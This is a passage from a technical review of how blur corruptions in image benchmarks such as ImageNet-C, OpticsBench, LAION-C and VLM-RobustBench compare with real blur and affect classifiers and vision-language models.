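The same geometry makes the benchmark's zoom blur look extreme. Moving toward a subject enlarges it by $Z/(Z-t)$, so the largest factor at severity 5, 1.30, requires the camera to cover 23% of the distance during one exposure. For a subject 3 metres away and an exposure of a sixtieth of a second, the camera would have to move at about 150 kilometres an hour. A photographer could produce a similar effect more easily by turning the zoom ring during the exposure.

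*3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* describes how to add distance to synthetic blur. The method needs a depth map, which records how far away each pixel is. For defocus, the program does the following:

1. It divides the scene into layers by distance.
2. It picks one region to keep in focus.
3. It blurs each layer according to its distance from that region, and stacks the layers back into one picture.

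For motion blur, the program turns the photograph into a cloud of points in space, moves a virtual camera along a path and renders the view from several positions. Another program fills in the gaps where the camera would see behind an object. Averaging the views smears near objects more than distant ones. Moving the camera forward gives a version of zoom blur in which near objects spread faster than the background. Only the camera moves, so the method doesn't cover a subject moving through a still scene.

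ImageNet photographs have no depth maps, so a neural network has to estimate them. On 1,280 images with known depth, a model's errors on blur made with estimated depth had a correlation of 0.79 with its errors on blur made with true depth.

To test whether depth makes defocus more realistic, *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* compares 200 images with depth-based defocus to images with the same effect made in Adobe After Effects, a commercial visual-effects program. The network in this test predicted surface orientation rather than object class. Its errors on the depth-based images had a correlation of 0.80 with its errors on the After Effects images, and the correlation was clearly weaker for ImageNet-C's uniform defocus. This is good evidence that depth-based blur can replace After Effects blur, but weaker evidence that it can replace real camera blur, because After Effects blur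 is also synthetic.

ImageNet-3DCC, a version of the benchmark with the 3D corruptions, ranks robust classifiers in broadly the same order as ImageNet-C, but the exceptions resemble those on real photographs. Adding DeepAugment to AugMix helped much less on the 3D corruptions than on the uniform ones. Rusak and colleagues' noise training, which beats AugMix on ImageNet-C, only matched it on ImageNet-3DCC. ImageNet-3DCC also includes fog, lighting and noise, so these differences may not all come from blur.

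A network that predicts surface orientation had an error of 7.84 on the After Effects images. Training on ImageNet-C's uniform corruptions lowered the error to 6.50, and adding the 3D corruptions lowered it to 4.94. The uniform corruptions alone therefore produced nearly half of the total reduction.

### The path of a shaking camera

Sayed and Brostow (2020), in *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection*, work on the shape of the streak instead of its variation with distance. Object detection means drawing a labelled box around each object in a picture. They simulate a camera that wanders while its shutter is open, using a method by Boracchi and Foi:

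1. The camera starts with a random velocity.
2. At each step its velocity changes by $$\Delta\mathbf{v} = P\,(\Delta\mathbf{v}_g - I\,\mathbf{x}_t)$$ Here $\Delta\mathbf{v}_g$ is a random push, $I\,\mathbf{x}_t$ pulls the camera back toward its starting point, and $P$ sets how nervous the camera is. Now and then it also gets a sudden jerk.
3. The simulation stops early for a short exposure. The five exposures range from a twenty-fifth of the path to all of it.
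4. The path becomes a blur kernel on a grid of 128 by 128 pixels.

A high $P$ gives a tangled kernel, and a low $P$ gives a nearly straight one. The 180,000 training kernels were generated using three values of $P$ and five exposures.

They also centred each kernel, so that the blurred object stays, on average, where it was in the sharp image. A kernel that starts at the centre and runs off to one side moves the object out of its bounding box. This can lower a detector's score by 8 to 10 points under the most severe blur, but it should affect a classifier much less, because the label doesn't depend on position.

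The test on real blur used RealBlur, a set of 4,738 pairs of blurred and sharp photographs of the same scenes, taken with two cameras whose shutters were linked. Two other sets, GoPro and REDS, contain synthetic blur made by averaging frames of high-speed video. The score is mean average precision, which rises when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms.

| Training of the detector | RealBlur, sharp | RealBlur, blurred | GoPro, blurred | REDS, blurred |
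|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.4 | 29.0 | 19.6 | 24.4 |
| AugMix, brightness and colour only | 43.9 | 29.6 | 19.1 | 23.5 |
| Camera-path blur, not centred | 40.5 | 34.5 | 25.7 | 28.8 |
| Camera-path blur, centred | 40.9 | 35.6 | 26.5 | 29.2 |
| Centred blur and AugMix | 42.8 | 36.8 | 27.1 | 28.7 |

Real blur lowered the ordinary detector's score by 13.4 points, and training on centred camera-path blur recovered about half of that loss, even though each training image was blurred with a single kernel regardless of how far away objects were. Uniform blur can therefore help prepare a detector for real blur, even if it looks unrealistic.

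Sayed and Brostow don't report a detector trained on straight-line motion blur, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the realistic path rather than from training on any motion blur. The only realistic feature they test separately on real photographs is centring, which added 1.2 points. AugMix alone barely helped, as expected from Mintun and colleagues' results for a version without shifts and rotations.

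None of the three sets has labelled boxes, so Sayed and Brostow ran a stronger detector on the sharp pictures and treated its output as correct when scoring. The scores are probably good enough for comparing training methods, but they are not true error rates.

### The shape of a lens's blur

ImageNet-C simulates defocus blur with a uniform disk. Real lenses, especially cheap or ageing ones, produce blur of other shapes. In *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023) built the OpticsBench benchmark to test whether the shape affects classifiers' robustness.

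A perfect lens turns the light from a distant point into a wavefront that converges on one spot. An imperfect lens bends the wavefront by an amount $W$, which optical engineers write as a weighted sum of standard patterns called Zernike polynomials. For light of wavelength $\lambda$, the blur kernel is then

$$h = \left|\,\mathcal{F}\{\text{aperture}\cdot e^{-2\pi i W/\lambda}\}\right|^2$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into waves. Choosing one polynomial at a time gives recognisable faults, such as coma, which draws a point out into a comet's tail, and trefoil, which gives it three arms. The calculation is separate for red, green and blue, so the kernels also leave coloured fringes. Müller and colleagues adjusted each kernel until it degraded test charts about as much as ImageNet-C's disk at the same severity.

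Müller and colleagues then tested 70 networks and compared each ranking with the ranking under disk blur. The average agreement, measured by Kendall's tau, was only 0.276. Ignoring ties, this means that the rankings put about 64% of network pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The equivalent figure for Real Blurry Images is 93%. They conclude that disk blur is only a weak proxy for robustness to lens faults.

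The top of the ranking was steadier than this average suggests. The top five always included vision transformers, which compare all parts of an image with each other. ResNet-50s trained with AugMix or DeepAugment reached the top ten at several severities. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from networks with similar scores changing places. Real Blurry Images compared only ten networks, some with widely different scores, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

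A single network had fairly similar error rates under different kernels of the same size. The table shows the accuracy of a DenseNet-161 on 100 ImageNet categories at severity 3, before and after training on the lens kernels.

| Kernel | Ordinary training | Trained on lens kernels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk (ImageNet-C) | 32.0% | 50.4% | 18.5 |
| Astigmatism | 26.8% | 57.0% | 30.2 |
| Coma | 29.5% | 57.8% | 28.3 |
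| Defocus and spherical | 27.0% | 56.7% | 29.7 |
| Trefoil | 30.1% | 59.7% | 29.6 |

With ordinary training, accuracy under disk blur predicted accuracy under each lens fault to within about 5 points. Disk blur was the only kernel missing from the training mix, and accuracy under it improved the least, though still by more than 18 points.

OpticsBench also simulates lens blur, and it uses one kernel for the whole picture, although a real lens blurs the corners differently from the centre. Müller and colleagues say that real blur would usually be smaller than their kernels, which makes their severities an upper limit for a whole image. ImageNet-C's disks are the same size, so they too are usually larger than real blur. *Surround-View Fisheye Optics in Computer Vision and Simulation* (2024) describes a study that simulated a common three-element lens at several amounts of defocus. The average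 precision for detecting cars fell from 78% to between 67% and 76%. That loss of 2 to 11 points is much smaller than the 37 points of accuracy that ResNet-50 loses to ImageNet-C's defocus, though the tasks are different.

Müller, Braun and Keuper have since added a second set of lens blurs and extended the tests to object detection, in *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection* (2025).

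### A broader question about natural images

The best-known evidence against synthetic tests comes from Taori and colleagues, who asked whether networks that resist synthetic corruptions also cope better with natural changes in images. They counted any new set of unmodified photographs as a natural change, so their study does not specifically test real blur. To keep general accuracy out of the comparison, they measured effective robustness, which is a network's accuracy beyond what its score on the usual test predicts.

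"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" evaluated 204 networks under 213 test conditions, including 38 corruptions. Effective robustness to the corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure. Hardly any training method that helped with the corruptions also helped on ImageNetV2.

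ImageNetV2 photographs aren't unusually blurry, so there is no particular reason to expect resistance to blur to help with whatever makes them harder than the original test set. One would expect a weak correlation even if ImageNet-C's blurs were perfect copies of real ones. Taori and colleagues say that their averages don't rule out a link between a specific corruption and a specific natural change. They found that performance under Gaussian blur predicted performance on new photographs better than performance under most other corruptions did, but training networks with Gaussian blur didn't improve their results on those photographs much.

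Hendrycks and colleagues present Real Blurry Images as a rebuttal, and call ImageNet-C a controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness. Their data support the narrower claim that classifiers that resist synthetic blur also tend to resist real blur. Synthetic corruptions may not be a good proxy for every other real-world change, and some of their own tests suggest they aren't. On photographs of French shopfronts, for example, error rates roughly doubled and no training method helped much.

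Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They compared scores on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions with scores on real photographs taken in fog, rain or snow, or at night. The average score over all synthetic corruptions correlated at 0.76 with the real scores. Scores on synthetic and real snow correlated at 0.87, but scores on synthetic and real fog correlated at only 0.35. Synthetic frost predicted scores in real fog better, at 0.68. Each corruption therefore needs its own comparison with real images, because its name does not guarantee what it predicts. The real photographs did not include a blur condition, and the study did not control for general accuracy, which alone can produce a high correlation.

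### Newer collections of real blur

Researchers have collected far more real blur since Real Blurry Images, but mostly to train programs that remove it. *GS-RealBlur* (2026) lists several sets of paired blurred and sharp images, including BSD, with 33,000 real pairs, and RSBlur, with 13,358 pairs that mix real and synthetic blur. It adds 13,209 real pairs at 3,840 by 2,160 pixels.

*Subtle Motion Blur Detection and Segmentation from Static Image Artworks* (2026) reports that deblurring programs trained on GoPro's averaged video frames fail on blur from a real exposure, and that the supposedly sharp frames often contain some blur themselves. However, deblurring programs are probably more sensitive than classifiers to differences between synthetic and real blur, because they have to reverse the blur pixel by pixel.

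Blur from subjects that move in front of a still camera has been studied less. For *Retrieval Robust to Object Motion Blur* (2024), researchers moved 35 objects in front of a camera and produced 13,093 images by averaging up to 200 frames at a time. The curved, accelerating paths are real, but averaging frames only simulates a long exposure, and the task is finding the same object in other pictures rather than classification.

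ImageNet-ES, introduced in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), is closer to ImageNet-C in form. It contains 202,000 real camera photos taken at different shutter speeds, apertures and light sensitivities. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), the camera photographed a monitor, and a later version used printed pictures. Shutter times range from 1/4 to 1/1000 of a second. But a still, flat picture produces no motion blur at slow shutter speeds and no defocus from differences in depth, so the set mainly tests exposure and sensor noise.

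The paired sets could support a better test than any of these. People could label the objects in the sharp picture of each pair, then run a classifier on both pictures. The difference between its scores on the sharp and blurred pictures would measure the effect of real blur, separately from anything else that makes the photographs hard to classify. Adding an ImageNet-C blur of matched strength to the sharp pictures would show, image by image, whether synthetic blur causes the same mistakes.

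## Whether blur still tests models trained on web images

Models trained on web images do far better on ImageNet-C than the networks of 2019 did. DINOv2 has an mCE of 28.2, against 76.7 for the original ResNet-50. Such models may have learned to recognise objects through unfamiliar damage, or they may have met many blurred pictures in training. The published evidence doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that blur still causes errors. In question answering, weak glass blur lowers the accuracy of recent vision-language models by about 8 points on average, and strong zoom blur lowers it by about 12.

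### Blur in web training data

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues argue that blurred photographs are no longer out of distribution for models trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. Blurred pictures are common on the web and most were left in the training data, so a good ImageNet-C score may reflect exposure to blur during training rather than generalisation. The similarity argument about training augmentation also applies here, although the altered images come from the web.

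Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms, and easily found pictures that look like the benchmark's noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions. The search doesn't show how common such pictures are or how strong the blur is once a model receives them. Models usually shrink their input to a few hundred pixels across, which also shrinks the blur. At severity 5, the benchmark's defocus blur has a radius of 10 pixels in a 224-pixel image, equivalent to about 134 pixels in a photograph 3,000 pixels wide. A snapshot that is slightly out of focus may therefore look sharp after it is shrunk.

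They also measured the distance between collections with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A network turns every image into a list of features, and the FID compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of those features in two collections:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

The paper that introduced LAION-C, a benchmark of unusual distortions, measured a distance from LAION of about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C. ImageNet-C is therefore closer to the web images overall, but its figure pools all its corruptions, so it is weak evidence about blur in particular.

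Li and colleagues' evidence of saturation is that average accuracy on ImageNet-C stays above or close to 60% and falls only slightly as severity rises, whereas accuracy on LAION-C falls steeply. They take the greater difficulty of LAION-C as a sign that it is further from the training data. That inference is weak because the low scores are partly by design. They set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer would do no better than chance.

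ImageNet-C still distinguishes between models. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on it, its ranking agreed with the LAION-C ranking at a Kendall's tau of 0.66, which means that the two benchmarks put about 83% of model pairs in the same order, ignoring ties. This suggests that ImageNet-C scores reflect more than exposure to blur and similar damage, since exposure alone would be a poor guide to performance on distortions that were new to the models. However, general ability could produce much of the agreement, because larger and more accurate models tend to do better on both benchmarks.

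### Six distortions that are rare on the web

Li and colleagues wanted distortions too artificial to occur often even among billions of web images, but still solvable by a system that recognises objects robustly. They chose six:

- mosaic: small pictures of matching colour replace the tiles of the image
- glitched: parts of the image and its colour channels shift sideways
- vertical lines: short, bent line segments redraw the image
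- geometric shapes: hundreds of circles, stars and squares cover it
- stickers: up to 1,200 small patches from other photographs cover it
- luminance checkerboard: alternate squares become much lighter or darker

They applied each distortion at five strengths to 273 photographs in each of 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, which produced 131,040 test images. They removed photographs that showed objects from more than one category. To check that the distorted images were still recognisable in principle, they trained a large vision transformer on the distortions themselves. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, so most of those images still contained enough information to identify the category.

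The main comparison covers 58 vision models, plus GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a sample of the images. The table shows some of the results. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 6%.

| Model or observer | ImageNet, unaltered | LAION-C, average | Glitched | Luminance | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA giant | 89.8% | 67.5% | 70.8% | 97.2% | 53.4% |
| ViT-L, trained with CLIP | 88.3% | 57.8% | 68.2% | 98.6% | 22.4% |
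| ViT-B, trained on ImageNet-21k | 85.5% | 47.1% | 62.0% | 71.4% | 17.6% |
| ViT-B, trained on LAION-2B | 85.4% | 36.4% | 35.8% | 54.0% | 19.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 81.2% | 19.9% | 20.8% | 23.4% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4o | – | 54.1% | 65.1% | 80.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | 50.2% | 46.2% | 84.4% | 38.1% |
| Best human | – | 55.2% | 78.7% | 63.4% | 35.7% |
| Average human | – | 47.0% | 71.0% | 53.1% | 29.1% |

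The two ViT-B rows give the most direct evidence about the effect of exposure. These vision transformers have the same nominal size and almost the same accuracy on unaltered photographs. One was pretrained on two billion captioned web images and the other on the full ImageNet collection of about 14 million photographs, yet the web-trained model is almost 11 points worse on LAION-C. Training on more web images evidently doesn't guarantee robustness to new distortions. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the web-trained model divides images into coarser patches and the training methods differ.

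The human scores came from 19 students, who each saw 600 images for 2.5 seconds each and picked one of the 16 categories for each image. The best models matched or slightly beat the best students on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, and beat them easily on the other three distortions, although people did best on the strongest vertical lines. Each student saw only two kinds of distortion, so the "best human" average combines different people.

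Part of the models' advantage may come from the background. The strongest stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suggest that models then rely on what is visible around it. Models and people also tend to fail on different images. Their agreement about which images are hard ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

These results count against the strongest version of the exposure argument. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models have become better at handling unexpected input, beyond any gain from familiar corruptions. But none of LAION-C's six distortions is a blur, so a high score can't show that a model would recognise blurred objects without having seen blur in training.

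### Blur in question answering

Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, found that blur still impairs vision-language models, even though their image encoders usually learn from web data. They tested 11 open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families in 133 altered settings, made up of 42 alterations at three strengths each and seven on-or-off changes such as flipping the image.

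The models answered multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks. MMBench tests perception and everyday reasoning about pictures, while MMMU-Pro has university-level questions with ten options each. The averages below cover the nine models that answered directly. The other two, which generate a long chain of reasoning first, served as a separate comparison.

Weak glass blur lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on MMBench and 5.5 on MMMU-Pro. Most of the other alterations lowered MMBench accuracy by less, even at their strongest. The table shows the average loss on MMBench, in points, for two of the families.

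| Alteration | Qwen3-VL: weak | Medium | Strong | InternVL3.5: weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 | 4.7 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 13.4 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 12.4 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

InternVL3.5 also lost 0.7, 3.1 and 7.3 points to weak, medium and strong motion blur. Gemma 3 lost about 13 points to strong zoom blur, and the Molmo2 models lost about 10. A later version of *VLM-RobustBench* covers 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and again reports an average loss of about 8 points from weak glass blur.

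This is good evidence that blur still matters, but it doesn't refute the exposure argument and may even support it. JPEG compression is everywhere on the web and did almost no harm. The ragged edges of synthetic glass blur must be far rarer there, as must zoom blur. Flipping a picture upside down and inverting its colours, which are also uncommon online, each lowered scores by about 10 points. Models that had mainly learned to cope with familiar damage would show this pattern, but so would models that cope with damage in general, if JPEG compression removes less of the information needed to answer the questions.

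### Why stronger glass blur did less harm

Zoom blur did more harm as its strength rose, as expected, but strong glass blur did less harm than weak glass blur. This pattern appears in all four model families. Gemma 3 lost 10.7 points to weak glass blur and 5.5 to strong, and the Molmo2 models lost about 6.9 and 6.1.

Saxena and colleagues suggest that glass blur disrupts the small square patches into which vision transformers divide an image. That could explain why glass blur is harmful, but not why stronger glass blur would be less harmful.

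A more likely explanation is that the strength setting in VLM-RobustBench changes only part of the corruption. Its parameter table lists one value per level for glass blur, the smoothing width σ (0.5, 0.9 and 1.3). ImageNet-C raises both the smoothing and the maximum distance that pixels are shifted. If VLM-RobustBench keeps that distance fixed, each higher level adds smoothing without moving pixels farther, and the extra smoothing hides the jagged edges that the shifts create.

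As a rough estimate, if displacement gave every pixel an independent error, the final smoothing would leave about 64% of the error's strength at σ = 0.5, 31% at 0.9 and 22% at 1.3. The smoothing before the displacement would weaken the jagged edges further, because neighbouring pixels would already have similar colours.

The fixed shift could also be large. If it were 4 pixels, the default in Albumentations, "weak" glass blur would move pixels far but smooth the image very little, and calling it mild would be misleading.

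All this is an inference from the parameter table. Saxena and colleagues say they will release their evaluation code, which would show the shift and the number of passes. Varying the smoothing (σ) and the shift separately on the same questions could also test the inference. If it is right, accuracy should rise with σ at a fixed shift and fall with the shift at a fixed σ.

Glass blur can still become harder for models trained on web images as its level rises. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) shows captions by LLaVA, an open vision-language model, for one photograph at five levels of glass blur. With an adversarially trained encoder called FARE, LLaVA described a table with a vase of flowers at level 1 and a table with a vase at level 2. By level 3 it described a view of a room with a window, and by level 5 a window with a person's reflection.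 One photograph can't establish a trend, but the captions show that a model's open-ended answers can stay fluent after it stops recognizing the object.

### What a severity level measures

Saxena and colleagues conclude more broadly that visual severity is a poor predictor of difficulty for vision-language models. They base this partly on comparing weak glass blur with strong changes of other kinds. But "weak" and "strong" only rank the settings of one alteration, and nobody has put the different alterations on a common scale. Ordinary networks show a similar mismatch. On CIFAR-10-C, one such network is far more accurate under brightness changes than under glass blur, although the strongest brightness change alters the pixel values more.

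The severity labels also aren't comparable across benchmarks. VLM-RobustBench lists zoom blur amounts of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.10. If 0.10 means that the largest copy is 10% bigger than the original, its strongest zoom blur is slightly milder than severity 1 in ImageNet-C, where the largest factor is 1.11. Its motion blur kernels are 5, 9 and 15 pixels wide, compared with 21 to 41 pixels in ImageNet-C, and its defocus radii are 1, 3 and 5 pixels, compared with 3 to 10. On pictures wider than 224 pixels, kernels of fixed width are even smaller relative to the image. The losses of 10 to 13 points under "strong" zoom blur may therefore come from a fairly mild blur.

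A better way to test whether severity measures difficulty is to check whether each alteration does more harm as it gets stronger. Saxena and colleagues count a violation whenever a weaker setting reduces accuracy more than the next stronger one. They found violations in 30.2% of cases on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. Three losses in random order would produce a violation five times out of six. Severity therefore predicts difficulty, but much less reliably on MMMU-Pro than on MMBench.

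Many of these violations are probably due to chance. At the weak setting, about 80% of the combinations of model and alteration on MMBench lowered the score by no more than one point. When effects are that small, a handful of questions can reverse their order. The glass blur result is more convincing because the reversal is larger and appears in every family.

### What questions add to classification

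A model can sometimes answer a question without the image. When Saxena and colleagues removed the images from MMBench, the nine models they tested still answered about 41% of questions correctly on average, compared with 88% with the images. On MMMU-Pro, the models scored 24% without images and 36% with them. The difference between the two scores, called visual gain, is the most accuracy a corruption can remove, unless it misleads the model into doing worse than it would with no image.

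Dividing the loss by the visual gain gives the relative corruption error:

$$\mathrm{RCE} = \frac{\text{accuracy on clean images} - \text{accuracy on altered images}}{\text{accuracy on clean images} - \text{accuracy without images}}$$

Comparing a model's score on blurred images with its score without images can change how serious a blur appears. InternVL3.5-8B scores 41.0% on MMMU-Pro with clean images and about 26.8% with none. Strong zoom blur lowers its score by 12.3 points to 28.7%, which is only about 2 points higher than with no images. Averaged over the nine models, strong zoom blur removes 78% of the benefit of the images on MMMU-Pro and 25% on MMBench.

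The ratio is unstable when the visual gain is small, and the samples are small. Saxena and colleagues used a fifth of each benchmark, which they report as 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro. The published MMMU-Pro scores imply fewer questions, because all nine clean accuracies are possible with 324, while five of them, including 31.5% and 40.7%, are impossible with 532. With 324 questions, the average loss of 5.5 points from weak glass blur is about 18 questions per model.

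The main MMBench result is more reliable. Weak glass blur turned about 2.4% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers from wrong to right and 10.6% from right to wrong, a net loss of 8.2 points. The standard error is about 1.2 points, which gives a plausible range of roughly 6 to 11 points for the loss. This range accounts for variation from the choice of questions but not from the randomness of the blur, because each question used a single random draw.

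Models still lose accuracy on altered images when they reason for longer. Qwen3-VL-8B scores 35.2% on MMMU-Pro when it answers directly, and its reasoning version scores 50.0%. Across all 133 altered settings, the reasoning version loses an average of 3.8 points, while the direct version loses about half a point. The reasoning version still answers far more questions correctly on altered images. It probably loses more because it uses more of the information in the images.

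Blur can also change the right answer to a question about a picture, though it rarely changes the right object label. Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, left motion and zoom blur out of their experiments because these blurs may change the meaning of a picture. Their test questions include "Has the ball been thrown?" and one about whether a horse is running down the street. Motion blur can make a standing horse look as if it is running, though not like a different animal. An answer that the benchmark marks wrong may then be a reasonable reading of the blurred picture.

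The objection probably can't explain most of the losses in VLM-RobustBench, because many questions about colour, style or written content have the same answer whether or not something appears to move. To check, a tester could have people answer the questions using the blurred images and exclude those where the blur changes their answers. Defocus blur, which Borszukovszki and colleagues kept, avoids the problem because it doesn't suggest movement.

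### Confidence under defocus blur

A wrong answer does less damage if it comes with low confidence. Borszukovszki and colleagues prompted GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, all from 2023 or 2024, to give a confidence between 0 and 100% with each answer. They asked 36 easy questions about everyday photographs and 29 hard ones about scenes in Japan, and corrupted the images with defocus blur, Gaussian noise and JPEG compression at five severities.

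They scored the models by expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. If $B_m$ is one of $M$ groups and $n$ is the number of answers, then

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

If a model states 90% confidence in ten answers and gets six right, that group has a gap of 30 points.

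On the easy questions, defocus blur lowered accuracy slightly and left confidence almost unchanged, so calibration worsened only a little. On the hard questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy clearly widened as the blur got stronger. In one case, Claude said with at least 60% confidence that a defocused photograph of a bridge in Kyoto was taken at Lake Como in Italy.

The models sometimes identified a picture as too blurred and refused to answer. Refusals were more common with defocus blur than with Gaussian noise, which the models occasionally misidentified as a pointillist painting. GPT-4V refused most often under defocus blur and had the best calibration. But Borszukovszki and colleagues left refusals out of the accuracy figures, which favours a model that declines the hardest questions. With 36 questions, a single answer changes accuracy by almost 3 percentage points. The finding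 of overconfidence is more reliable than the exact size of any one gap because it recurs across models and tasks.

### Image encoders and closed models

Most open vision-language models use an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers called embeddings. OpenAI trained CLIP's image encoder together with a text encoder, so that a photograph and its caption get similar embeddings. CLIP can then classify a photograph by finding the category name whose embedding is closest to the photograph's.

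Corruptions make CLIP's image embeddings harder to tell apart. *Mint* (2025) found that the spread of embeddings, both within each category and between categories, shrank as severity rose for all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, including the four blurs. The spread between categories also correlated very closely with accuracy. If photographs of dogs and boats end up with similar embeddings, a small error is enough to change the label. The correlation doesn't prove that the shrinkage causes the mistakes, since lost detail could produce both.

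Noise may be a bigger problem for CLIP than blur. *SwordBench* tested CLIP on 19 corruptions in a task that involved recognising particular concepts. Only Gaussian noise and shot noise lowered accuracy consistently across versions of the encoder.

Differences between encoders are harder to establish. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) found CLIP models more robust than other ImageNet models on six of ten visual factors, and more inclined to classify by shape. The factors are properties such as colour, texture and object size, so the study doesn't measure blur, although Erol (2026) describes them as corruption types in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*. A preference for shape might still help with some blurs.

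Erol's own experiment compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with SmolVLM2-500M, which has about a fifteenth as many parameters and a different encoder. On 100 images that both models had handled correctly, Gaussian blur lowered each model's accuracy by 3 points. The sample is too small to show that the encoders are equally robust. The blur was also milder than its stated σ of 2 pixels, because the 5-pixel-wide kernel cut off the outer part of the Gaussian curve, leaving an effective σ of about 1.3 pixels.

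Results for closed models depend heavily on the task. In Chen's 2026 study, blur reduced the accuracy of several current closed models about as much as it reduced people's. Charts are more demanding because reading them can require making out small numbers or thin lines. In *Losing the Plot* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy on clean charts, at 88%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on chart questions fell to 45% under strong motion blur and 51% under strong defocus. Some of the altered charts were almost impossible for people too, so these scores partly reflect lost information.

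*BRUCE* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) tested newer closed models on science questions, but its published accuracies are averaged over Gaussian blur, low contrast, cropping and rotation. On ScienceQA's chemistry questions, these alterations lowered Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy from 58.5% to 43.6% and GPT-4.1's from 85.1% to 80.3%. The Claude figures may be unreliable, because its accuracy averaged 68.7% when a separate test cut away parts of the same images, ten points higher than on the complete images. On another chemistry benchmark, Claude scored 0% on clean images and 13.6% on cropped ones.

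A fault in the prompts or in the program that read the answers could produce such results. Rehman and Shafique reject that explanation partly because repeated runs gave the same zero. But every run used the same prompts and program, so any fault in them would recur. The scores are therefore poor evidence about how Claude handles blur.

### Separating exposure from generalisation

The most direct test would be to remove blurred pictures from a web collection, train a model on the rest, and compare it with a model trained on a random selection of the same size. According to *LAION-C*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues have already shown that test sets defined by artistic style overlap with LAION-400M. Blur needs its own experiment because artistic style and blur are different properties.

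Filtering would be difficult to do well. A portrait often has a sharp face and a blurred background, so the filter would have to check the subject separately. It should check each picture at the size the model receives, since shrinking can remove blur. It would also disproportionately remove sports and night scenes, so the comparison collection should lose the same subjects. The filter would have to miss very few blurred pictures, since a network can learn to handle a corruption that appears in only a small share of its training images, as Mintun and colleagues found.

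If exposure explains the good scores, the filtered model should score much lower on defocus and motion blur but about the same on LAION-C's distortions. If the model generalises instead, its blur scores should barely change. Adding known amounts of blur back into the filtered collection would show how much exposure a model needs.

An easier test would keep the same model and change the blur. Researchers could blur the same photographs with a familiar kernel, such as a defocus disk, and with kernels that no ordinary camera produces, matched so that people find the resulting images equally hard to recognise. A model that relies on having seen similar blur in training should do worse with the unfamiliar kernels. Glass blur already resembles such a test, but its random displacement of pixels both removes real detail and adds false detail, so a poor score on it has more than one possible cause.

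Comparisons between encoders also need the same training data. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares OpenAI's CLIP models, which share a training dataset but differ in network type, input size and patch size. Its corruptions include Gaussian and motion blur. Because every model had the same exposure to blur in training, any differences under blur must come from the design or from chance in training. Training one design on datasets with different amounts of blur would measure the effect of exposure.
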